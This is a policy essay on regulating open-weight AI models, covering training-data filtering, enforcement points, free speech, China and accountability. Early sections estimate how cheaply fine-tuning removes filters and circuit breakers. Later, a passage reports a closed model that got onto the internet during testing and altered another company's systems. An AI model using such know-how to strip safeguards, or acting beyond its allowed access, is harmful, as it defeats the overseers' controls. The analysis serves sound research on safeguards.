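O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% on the standard version of this test by always choosing the longest of the four answers. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a second version in which the model rated each answer separately. On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

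The filtered models also resisted retraining on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. That was more than ten times as much retraining as defences added after training could withstand. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models.

But a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no safeguard they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. They point out that a person who has already found the right document gains less from the model. That is reassuring for simple questions, but less so for long projects, where much of the difficulty is knowing what to look for. Casper and colleagues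 know of no direct test of whether a model trained in a field searches better than one without that training.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but the computation is cheap. Retraining a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. For the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, that gives

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

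A single modern AI chip can do this retraining in about ten hours, for around $50. A model a hundred times larger would cost about $5,000 to retrain on the same amount of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable material.

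Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found a similar trend in small language models, which is encouraging because published models keep getting larger.

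Restoring the lost ability also cost more for larger models, but at most about $80 even for the largest protein model. The larger models needed more material as well as more computation, so the $5,000 estimate for a large language model may be too low. The estimate would have to be hundreds of times too low for the cost of computation to stop a well-funded group.

Finding the material may be a bigger obstacle. The researchers who built the harmless biology test and its accompanying collection of documents say the work cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much harder. The difficulty will differ between fields. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, took their viral proteins from a public database, so anyone could obtain what the filter had removed. Filtering is probably most useful where the dangerous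 knowledge is scattered or secret and takes an expert to recognise.

### Halving the data

OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss had much less effect. The company screened the training text for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut this way. After both models were trained to comply with harmful requests, they scored about equally on biology tests.

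The comparison is rough because the two models also differed in other ways. Still, it is unsurprising that halving the data on a subject has little effect, since important facts appear in many documents and a model can learn them from those that remain. O'Brien and colleagues removed all the hazardous material they could identify and accepted the loss of many harmless documents. Both approaches would equally satisfy a rule that only required developers to "filter hazardous data".

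### Why hacking is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. The details of how a particular virus spreads are one example, because a model is unlikely to work them out from unrelated text. Toxicity is a general tendency rather than precise knowledge, and filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic. In some experiments, it made them easier to trick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

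Hacking is partly a matter of knowledge, but it depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. Programmers who repair flaws and attackers who exploit them both have to read unfamiliar code, work out how it can fail and run tests to confirm it. A developer can delete descriptions of past attacks from the training data, but deleting everything that teaches a model to understand software would ruin it as a coding assistant. Filtering documents also doesn't remove what a model learns by solving programming tasks. Casper and colleagues treat filtering such intertwined skills as an open question.

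Moonshot has provided some evidence on it. Before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the release would not extend what open models could do. It also trained a version without these cuts and gave both a test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results:

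| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, and lowered its performance from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it. By the standard of marginal risk, that is a real achievement. But the released model kept 83% of the improvement over K3, so most of the gain in hacking did not depend on the material that Moonshot removed.

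This filtering differed from that in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts did not remove anything K3 had learned from its original data. A developer that filtered from the start might achieve more. The 81% also applies only to the model as Moonshot released it, and does not show how cheaply someone could close the remaining gap.

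Government tests suggest that the released model is still very capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. It was the first open-weight model to do so, and it did not refuse the tasks. Moonshot's cuts may have limited its performance, but they did not stop it from matching a closed model.

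### What a regulator can ask for, and what it cannot check

A regulator could reasonably require developers to publish filters and refusal training with their models to benefit ordinary users. When it judges the risk of a deliberate attack, it should assume that the attacker has removed both. It could also require developers who filter training data to report which subjects they removed, how much they removed, at what stage of training, and how they measured the effect. Casper and colleagues found that model documentation often omits these details, which makes it hard to tell why one filter worked and another did not. A comparison like Moonshot's, between versions trained with and without the filtering, would be especially useful. Training the full model twice would be too expensive, but a developer could make the comparison on smaller models.

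The most informative requirement would be an independent estimate of the money, expertise and material needed to restore the removed capability. Testers would need the weights, because they would have to retrain the model as well as question it. AISI's safeguards researchers rate careful selection of training data and audits with full access as two of the most important measures for open models.

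A law requiring safeguards that nobody can remove would go too far, because no such safeguard exists. No safeguard tested so far would meet even a rule that restoring a dangerous capability must cost at least $1 million in computation. A legislator who wants to keep the most dangerous models unpublished should ban their publication explicitly rather than set a requirement that no developer can meet.

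Developers can keep more control by holding back part of the model. Casper and colleagues discuss running some of it on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's servers. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Users also lose much of what they wanted from an open model, because they cannot run it independently. Another technique confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training. The developer can delete these weights before publication and keep the complete model for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Anyone with suitable material could still try to retrain the published version.

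A regulator cannot tell from the weights whether a developer filtered its data as promised. It would also need the training data and records, and a way to confirm that they belong to the published model. Researchers are working on technical proofs of how a model was trained, but Casper and colleagues still list this as an open problem. Retraining is an indirect check. If a model recovers knowledge of a subject within a few dozen training steps, the knowledge was probably still present but suppressed. Slow recovery is consistent with the knowledge being absent, but it could also mean that the testers chose a poor retraining method.

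O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A developer can report that its testers needed three weeks and $50,000 to restore a capability, and a regulator can repeat the work, but neither can know what material a hostile government already holds.

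## Who can enforce a condition on release

A government that decides what a developer must show before publishing a model also needs power over someone who can stop the upload or limit the model's spread or use afterward. It could act against the developer, the platform that distributes the weights, the cloud company that rents computers to run them, or anyone who sends the model across a border.

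| Point of control | Law in December 2026 | Whom it reaches | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | EU safety duties and withdrawal orders; reporting duties in some US states; voluntary federal review | Companies that do business there | Developers elsewhere; copies already made |
| Download platform | Removal of illegal or infringing material | Hugging Face and similar sites | File sharing; foreign platforms |
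| Cloud provider | US limits on chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Data centres that need American chips | Private machines; Chinese chips |
| Border | US export licences, which exclude published material | Closed models | Published weights |

### The developer, before publication

Only the developer can keep a model from becoming public, and the EU has the most law covering the stage before release. The AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and Article 93 lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers don't need approval to publish, so the Commission would have to act after the developer notifies it and before the upload, because a recall after that would come too late.

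American states require less than the EU. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the laws of California and New York with an Illinois bill that was awaiting signature in June 2026. All three apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments, by the time they deploy it. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but a developer that reports a serious risk and publishes the weights anyway has met the reporting duty.

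The federal government has only a voluntary review. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invited certain developers to share models with the government before release, so officials could assess the risks to cybersecurity and national security. The review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy who spoke anonymously to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check it. Hess says the exemption covers models made by American companies, while others think it covers Chinese models too. The difference matters little in practice, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer for an American security review.

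Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exemption is a mistake. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) credits it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. In his view, they won more than they needed. His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be odd to exempt that version from the review on the grounds that nobody could recall it after release.

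MacCarthy also calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. If he is right, the exemption gives developers who dislike the review a reason to publish.

### What the three federal bills would change

By early December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

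| Bill | Who tests the model | Conditions on release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |

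None of the three would override stronger state laws, though earlier proposals would have. Trahan's June draft with the Republican Jay Obernolte would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described in September a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws.

If MONITOR's licence covers published weights as well as hosted models, developers could release the weights of advanced models only under certain conditions. FRONTIER would disrupt open developers least because it would give them no federal standard to meet, though they would face an outside check and a possible block.

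The sponsors of SAFE AI released an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. They present the bill as ordinary safety regulation. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills, says companies should show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use. The announcement does not mention open weights.

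Critics say the draft would end open release. A bill can do that without a ban if open developers cannot meet its conditions, as Nobel and colleagues argued about California's SB 1047. The government would test a SAFE AI model before any internal or external deployment, which would include publishing its weights. The effect on open release would then depend largely on the standards that officials write. A duty to monitor use, like SB 1047's, would in practice rule out publishing the weights, but a limit on what the model can do after tampering would still allow open release of weaker models.

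The liability provision may be a bigger threat to open release. SAFE AI would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company that has published its weights could face claims over systems that others have modified and connected to tools it has never seen. Unless the law shifted responsibility to whoever made the changes, cautious lawyers would advise against publishing the weights of any model near the frontier.

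The charge is therefore plausible for the strongest American models. If the final law covers only frontier models, the charge is weaker for the small and medium-sized models that make up most open releases. The charge also has little to do with Chinese developers, since the Commerce Department cannot place evaluators in Moonshot's Beijing offices. Without a rule for imported models, the bill would mainly burden American developers.

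The bill's timing is another weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If open models continue to trail closed ones by the current lag, they could by then match closed models that don't exist yet.

### The download platform

Hugging Face is an American company, so it is an obvious place to enforce a ban. Existing law lets copyright owners demand the removal of infringing files, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to act on notices of illegal content, but neither makes a model illegal for being good at hacking.

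Congress could create such a prohibition, and its 2024 law on TikTok is a precedent. That law forbade app stores and hosting companies to distribute the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing it, so a ban of this kind also needs a government willing to enforce it. For open weights, the legal publication Lawfare mentions the similar idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table".

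Such an order works best before the developer uploads the weights, and there is sometimes time to issue one. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July. An order in those eleven days could have kept the weights off Hugging Face, though not off Chinese platforms such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

A late order accomplishes much less. In the three weeks that CAISI took to publish its findings on GLM-5.3, a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b would have been downloaded around two million times. Many of those would be repeat downloads by automated systems, but a single person could put the file on a file-sharing network.

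### The cloud provider

The most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Most users therefore rent computers, often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a government can order these companies not to run a banned model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but agrees that firms providing access to models are often well placed to deal with misuse. How much responsibility hosts should bear for their customers' conduct is a separate question from whether they may offer a model at all.

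A cloud company would find it harder to stop a customer who rents a bare machine and loads an unlabelled model file onto it. The company would have to inspect what its customers run, and many businesses pay for a service that doesn't do this. Someone planning a single crime also doesn't need full capacity, and can run a compressed version of the model slowly on cheaper equipment.

The United States already uses controls on data centres to slow the training of new models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, restricts American chips for overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in certain countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that these countries include China. Chip sellers and data centre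 operators must check who owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia, but makes an exception for American companies.

This could delay the next Chinese model, open or closed, but a licence for chips would not affect weights that are already public. It also gives Chinese developers more reason to use domestic chips, which are weaker and scarcer but outside American control.

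### The border

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, technology and information between countries. The American controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act (Cremean, 2026), and they can lead a developer to withdraw a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. If Anthropic had published the weights the day before, the order would not have affected anyone who had already downloaded them.

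American export rules also exclude most published material. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a worldwide licence for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, two days before it was due to take effect, and the November chip rule formally rescinded it. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that Chinese legal scholars have noticed the gap. Uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as publishing them, so American export law does not restrict it. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling weights.

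That is about right for exports, but too strong for imports. The Commerce Department can ban transactions in technology from countries it treats as adversaries, and did so in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. But the statute behind this power exempts "informational materials". In 2020 a federal judge relied on that exemption to block an earlier attempt to remove TikTok from app stores, and a company that wanted to keep using Chinese weights would surely try the same argument.

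The Entity List is another option, but it is less suited to the purpose than it sounds. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list. Others need a licence to export to a listed company, but the listing does not by itself stop an American from downloading what the company has published.

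Congress could extend export controls to published weights. According to an essay in Just Security, developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse. A developer that could not confirm where its downloaders are would have to stop publishing weights, even though the law would nominally restrict only exports.

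### Whether a ban binds only the law-abiding

The usual objection to a ban is that it would stop only the people who obey it. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says weights spread around the world within minutes of publication. An American ban would keep the weights from legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material without expecting every criminal to comply. He also denies that a banned model would be easy to get, because people need a platform to download it from and servers to run it on, and American law can reach the biggest of both. A ban would push dangerous models into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies will not go. He accepts that a ban would not reach offshore facilities and foreign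 users, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow technical risks. He would also require any model sold in the United States, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with American safety rules, which would give the US government something to bargain with.

His reply is convincing about businesses and casual criminals. A company will not build a product on a model that its cloud provider refuses to run, and a developer that loses those customers has less reason to publish. A ban would also deter some casual criminals, since many people give up when something stops being easy.

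Enforcement works less well against organised criminals and hostile states, who have the skill to find a copy and can rent or own the machines to run it. The comparison with guns also fails here, because a confiscated gun is gone and making another takes materials and work, whereas copying a file takes almost no effort or money. Copyright is a closer comparison. Enforcement has made piracy inconvenient enough that most people pay, but anyone determined to find a pirated film still can.

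A ban can even make things worse if the model is as useful for defence as for attack. After GLM-5.3 came out, a ban would have taken it from American companies that wanted to find flaws in their own software, but foreign attackers would have kept it. The loss matters less if the companies can use an equally good closed model, as they could in September 2026. For a model that helps mainly with biological weapons, ordinary users lose little from a ban, and any reduction in the number of copies is worth having.

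The objection is much weaker before publication. If the developer never uploads the weights, foreign criminals have nothing to download. A state that can reach the developer should therefore act against the developer before release, and use platforms and clouds to limit the damage from releases it could not prevent.

### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a requirement to get a licence before publishing weights would have to survive a First Amendment challenge, and no court has settled whether the amendment protects weights. In the nearest precedent, the State Department used its export rules to refuse Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, permission to share an encryption program called Snuffle. As Lawfare recounts, a district court held in the 1990s that his source code was speech, just like his academic paper, and that the restriction was an unconstitutional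 prior restraint. A prior restraint blocks speech in advance rather than punishing it afterwards, and American courts rarely allow one.

That court relied on the fact that people can read source code, which is not true of a trillion weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They nevertheless classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint by an administrative agency, so a legislator drafting a licence cannot safely assume that free speech is irrelevant.

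Others would protect much more. Barthold's *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive a model's output whatever its source, and that choosing training data and setting guardrails are editorial decisions like a newspaper's. The weights result from those decisions, so the argument could easily extend to them. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued to the NTIA that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

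Even if weights are speech, a state can regulate what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but treated the order as aimed at the program's function rather than its message. The same reasoning could support a release rule based on a model's hacking ability, but not a rule against models that express certain views.

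*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme, however the courts eventually classify weights. Supreme Court case law suggests what these protections would be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court held that a state film censorship board must decide within a short, fixed period, allow prompt review by a judge, and bear the burden of proving its case. Other rulings require narrow and definite standards, so that an official cannot refuse a licence on a hunch.

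These requirements are hard to reconcile with safety testing, because a thorough attempt to restore a removed capability can take weeks. If the deadline passed without a decision, the usual rule would favour letting the developer publish, and a mistaken release could not be undone. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring developers to hand over the model early and giving the agency enough staff to finish on time. It would also need to define the forbidden capability in terms of test results, because a power to block whatever seems unacceptably dangerous would be hard to defend in court.

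A Chinese company publishing from abroad probably cannot claim First Amendment rights, but its American users might. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law burdened their right to receive it.

### China's support for open models, and the proposals to limit it

The Chinese government has more power over the leading open models than the US government does, because their developers are in China. Webster considers it certain that the Chinese government could stop these companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means, but it has not done so. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster points out that in the same speech Xi asked for security,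 controllability and measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

Cheung and Wang explain why openness suits Beijing for now. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had 5% as much as America and was two years behind as a result. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models at their own expense, and gives Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their products for. It also lets government, banks and the army run models offline on secret data, without depending on a supplier that could cut them off.

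The Chinese government also doesn't seem to fear dissidents using open models. Webster thinks officials trust their surveillance of the domestic internet to trace any large AI-assisted campaign. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely reason for a future crackdown.

Several Chinese scholars have proposed limits that would apply before technology is opened. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. For basic, general-purpose technology, developers would only have to file with a regulator before opening it. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core technology that bears on national security would normally stay closed or be opened only within a strictly controlled scope.

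Chen's middle tier would let developers open models only on conditions, and it would probably cover the models that matter most to foreign users. Sorting models into tiers would be difficult, since a coding model like GLM-5.3 is a commercial product, a frontier system and a hacking tool at once. Another scholar, Huang Li, would instead use a list of prohibited capabilities. Developers could not publish weights that help people make biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the rule about finding flaws would already exclude most good coding models.

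None of this is law, but it has moved a little beyond academic debate. In late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. The Ministry of Commerce has also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. The ministry would not need a new statute to start imposing limits, because China already has a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence, and it added recommendation algorithms in 2020 during the dispute over TikTok. But Chinese labs have continued to publish since those meetings, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn.

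If China adopted a scheme like Chen's, it would do more to limit the spread of dangerous open models than any of the American bills. But the scheme would apply Chinese criteria, which give no special weight to the safety of, for example, American hospitals.

### Countries that rely on other people's models

Most governments cannot enforce anything against the developers of frontier models, and few could build such a model themselves. According to an essay in Just Security, they will adapt open models to local languages and laws. The essay warns that they would turn to Chinese models if the United States shut down its own open releases. Some already have, including Singapore, whose national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025.

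These countries object to a release condition on grounds of sovereignty. When the US or Chinese government decides that a model is too dangerous to publish, it also decides what a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta may run, without giving either country a say. Anthropic's shutdown in June is an example, because customers worldwide lost access to two models at once over a letter from a US government department.

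Open weights protect against that kind of loss because a country that has downloaded a model keeps it whatever another government does next. A refusal of access would only cut the country off from later models. A translation service or a tax office could manage with an old model for years, but cyber defenders would fall behind as attackers moved on to newer ones.

A country that adopts an open model still depends on its supplier in other ways. Cheung and Wang quote the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He considers this more persuasive than exporting rules on their own. A ministry with its own copy can fine-tune away the political biases it notices, but it is unlikely to notice all of them.

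Diplomacy has produced no guarantee of access. APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States and China, issued its Chengdu Statement at a meeting on digital policy and AI on 23 July 2026. APEC commitments are voluntary, so the statement gives no member a right to a model that another member's government withholds. In *Where the Weight Lies*, an essay with Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, Meyers (2026) begins with the APEC meeting and asks what a ban on open-weight models would mean for digital sovereignty.

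Countries without frontier developers could instead ask for a say in the conditions. If the United States and China agreed on a narrow list of capabilities that nobody should publish, other governments could help write it and send experts to check the tests. They could also ask for their defenders to get early access to a withheld model, as selected companies did with Mythos Preview. A government that had both a say in the conditions and early access would have less reason to object when a developer withheld the weights.

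## Why publishing a model does not by itself make anyone accountable

Rules on release decide whether the public gets a model, but many supporters of openness also expect publication to make the people behind AI systems answer for what those systems do. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with 75 registrants from universities, companies, charities and government. One group wrote "open = unbiased" among its proposals. Other participants thought the value of an open model depends on how people build, govern and use it.

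### From properties to effects

Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, provide a way to test the first group's view. They point out that people use "openness" for the properties of a release (downloadable weights, a permissive licence), for the actions these allow (studying or modifying the model), and for the effects they hope will follow, such as transparency or autonomy. Someone who expects publication to bring accountability is relying on a chain:

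properties → actions → effects

The developer controls most of a release's properties, but has much less say over what people can do as a result. For example, a licence may let anyone modify a model even though hardly anyone can afford to fine-tune it.

Paris and Rismani give a longer, fictional example. An organisation trains a language model for a minority community's dialect and publishes the weights, code, training data and documentation under a free licence. It hopes that local developers, teachers and civic institutions will adapt the model and gain more control over the technology they use. This is a favourable case for openness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists easier adaptation to neglected languages among the main benefits of open weights.

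Several obstacles may remain after a model is published. Some speakers of the dialect may not know what "open source" means, so they never learn that they are allowed to download and change the model. Others may lack money or training, or live under restrictive rules on digital infrastructure. A grant for computers will not bring speakers into discussions of AI development if developers never hold those discussions in the dialect. The organisation may also have trained the model on data that someone else owns, and the owner could refuse to publish later versions. Finally, local institutions might successfully adapt the model as the licence allows but be unable to maintain it without constant help from the organisation that made it.

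The approach comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system. A car whose brakes pass every bench test is still dangerous if its self-driving software applies them too late. The dialect example shows how openness can fail in a similar way, but because it is fictional, it can't show how often this happens.

### A harmful answer at a clinic

Another invented case applies the same chain to accountability. A clinic puts an assistant on its website to answer patients' questions when doctors are away. A software company made the assistant by fine-tuning a published model on medical leaflets and old patient messages, and the clinic runs it on its own server. An open model is a sensible choice because it lets the clinic keep patient data in-house and costs little to fine-tune, as *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance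 and Safeguards* notes. One Saturday, a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to take for back pain. The assistant suggests ibuprofen without mentioning that combining the two drugs can cause serious bleeding. The patient takes the ibuprofen and ends up in hospital.

An investigator can download the original model immediately, without asking anyone for permission. They can ask it the patient's question a thousand times in different wordings, count how often it leaves out the warning, and compare it with other open models. They can also fine-tune it on medical text to see whether it then leaves out the warning more often.

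These tests are useful, but a clean result doesn't clear the original developer. Suppose the model gives the warning all 1,000 times. If $p$ is the true rate of omissions, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.3%. A model with that rate would still leave out the warning 30 times in 10,000 conversations.

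More importantly, the investigator has not tested the assistant that the patient used, and still needs five pieces of information that the published weights do not contain. *LAAF* breaks accountability into an actor, a forum, standards, a process for explaining conduct, and consequences, which helps to explain why each piece matters.

The investigator first needs to know which version of the model the clinic was running. The software company changed the weights when it fine-tuned the model, and may have compressed them or sent updates since. Until the investigator knows the version, they cannot tell whether to question the original developer or the software company, so they have no definite actor to hold accountable.

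They also need the instructions the assistant was given. Someone at the clinic or the software company may have told it to keep its answers short and avoid alarming patients, which could be why it dropped the warning. The person who wrote that instruction ought to explain it, but a court can't ask them to if it doesn't know the instruction exists.

Accountability also depends on logs. The patient may or may not have told the assistant about the warfarin, and only a record of the conversation would settle it. Running the model locally keeps that record private, but also leaves it with the clinic, which has the most reason to fear it. If the clinic kept no logs, nobody can check its account of what happened.

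The investigator also can't learn from the weights who approved the assistant for use with patients or what testing they required first. Without this information, the investigator has no standard for judging the clinic and no particular person to hold to it.

Finally, someone has to pay for the patient's treatment. A customer cannot hold a downloaded file to a contract, as Taboga (2026) observes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, so who pays depends on local law. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, consider Chinese hospitals that run DeepSeek on their own systems. They conclude that after a misdiagnosis, the hospital and its doctors would more likely be liable for bad treatment than the model's maker for a defective product, because Chinese rules treat medical AI as an aid to a doctor who makes the final decision. That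 reasoning fits the invented clinic less well, because no doctor saw the assistant's answer. Chinese courts had apparently not tested the question. Wang and Zhou found no such dispute in the public case database, and a widely shared report of the country's first AI misdiagnosis trial turned out to be fake.

Real hospitals have left similar gaps. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and found 58 deployments of DeepSeek in 48 of them. The hospitals reported using it to help with diagnosis in 60% of deployments and to recommend treatment in 40%.

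| What the hospital disclosed | Share of the 58 deployments |
|---|---|
| Which version of DeepSeek it used | 45% |
| That it assessed the model before use | 36% |
| Any results of that assessment | 22% |
| Risks and how it would deal with them | 9% |
| How it carried out the assessment | 0% |

A patient or journalist with only the public announcements and DeepSeek's published weights could not have worked out what most of these systems were. Such announcements tend to be promotional, and the hospitals may have kept better records internally.

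### Seeing a system and holding someone to account

The argument that transparency isn't enough for accountability predates the current debate over open models. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) objected that people often equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They doubted that anyone could fully open a "black box", or that doing so would be enough.

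Anyone can look at a model's published weights, but no one can read through billions of numbers and find out why an answer lacked a warning. Researchers learn about a model mostly by testing it, which shows what it tends to do but only sometimes why.

Governing a model is a separate problem from publishing it. Suppose the investigator publishes proof that the original model often omits drug interactions. The developer may fix the next version, or may not reply at all. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) divides accountability into three phases: information, deliberation and consequences. Publishing weights contributes to the first, but it doesn't create a forum or oblige anyone to answer to one. It also doesn't give the patient a part in the process. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people who have been harmed, or their representatives, deserve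 a place in the forum, and for that they need a right to complain to someone who must respond.

Publicity can still have consequences. A large developer has good reason to fear headlines about dangerous medical advice, while a small, little-known software company has much less to lose.

Disclosure also needs an audience with the time and skill to use it, which is the central point of *Transparent to whom*. When that audience is too small, serious flaws can go unnoticed even in open-source software. Haese and Peukert recall one that came to light in 2014 in OpenSSL, security software that much of the internet relies on. The faulty code had been public for about two years, and anyone was free to find the flaw, but the project was badly short of money and people.

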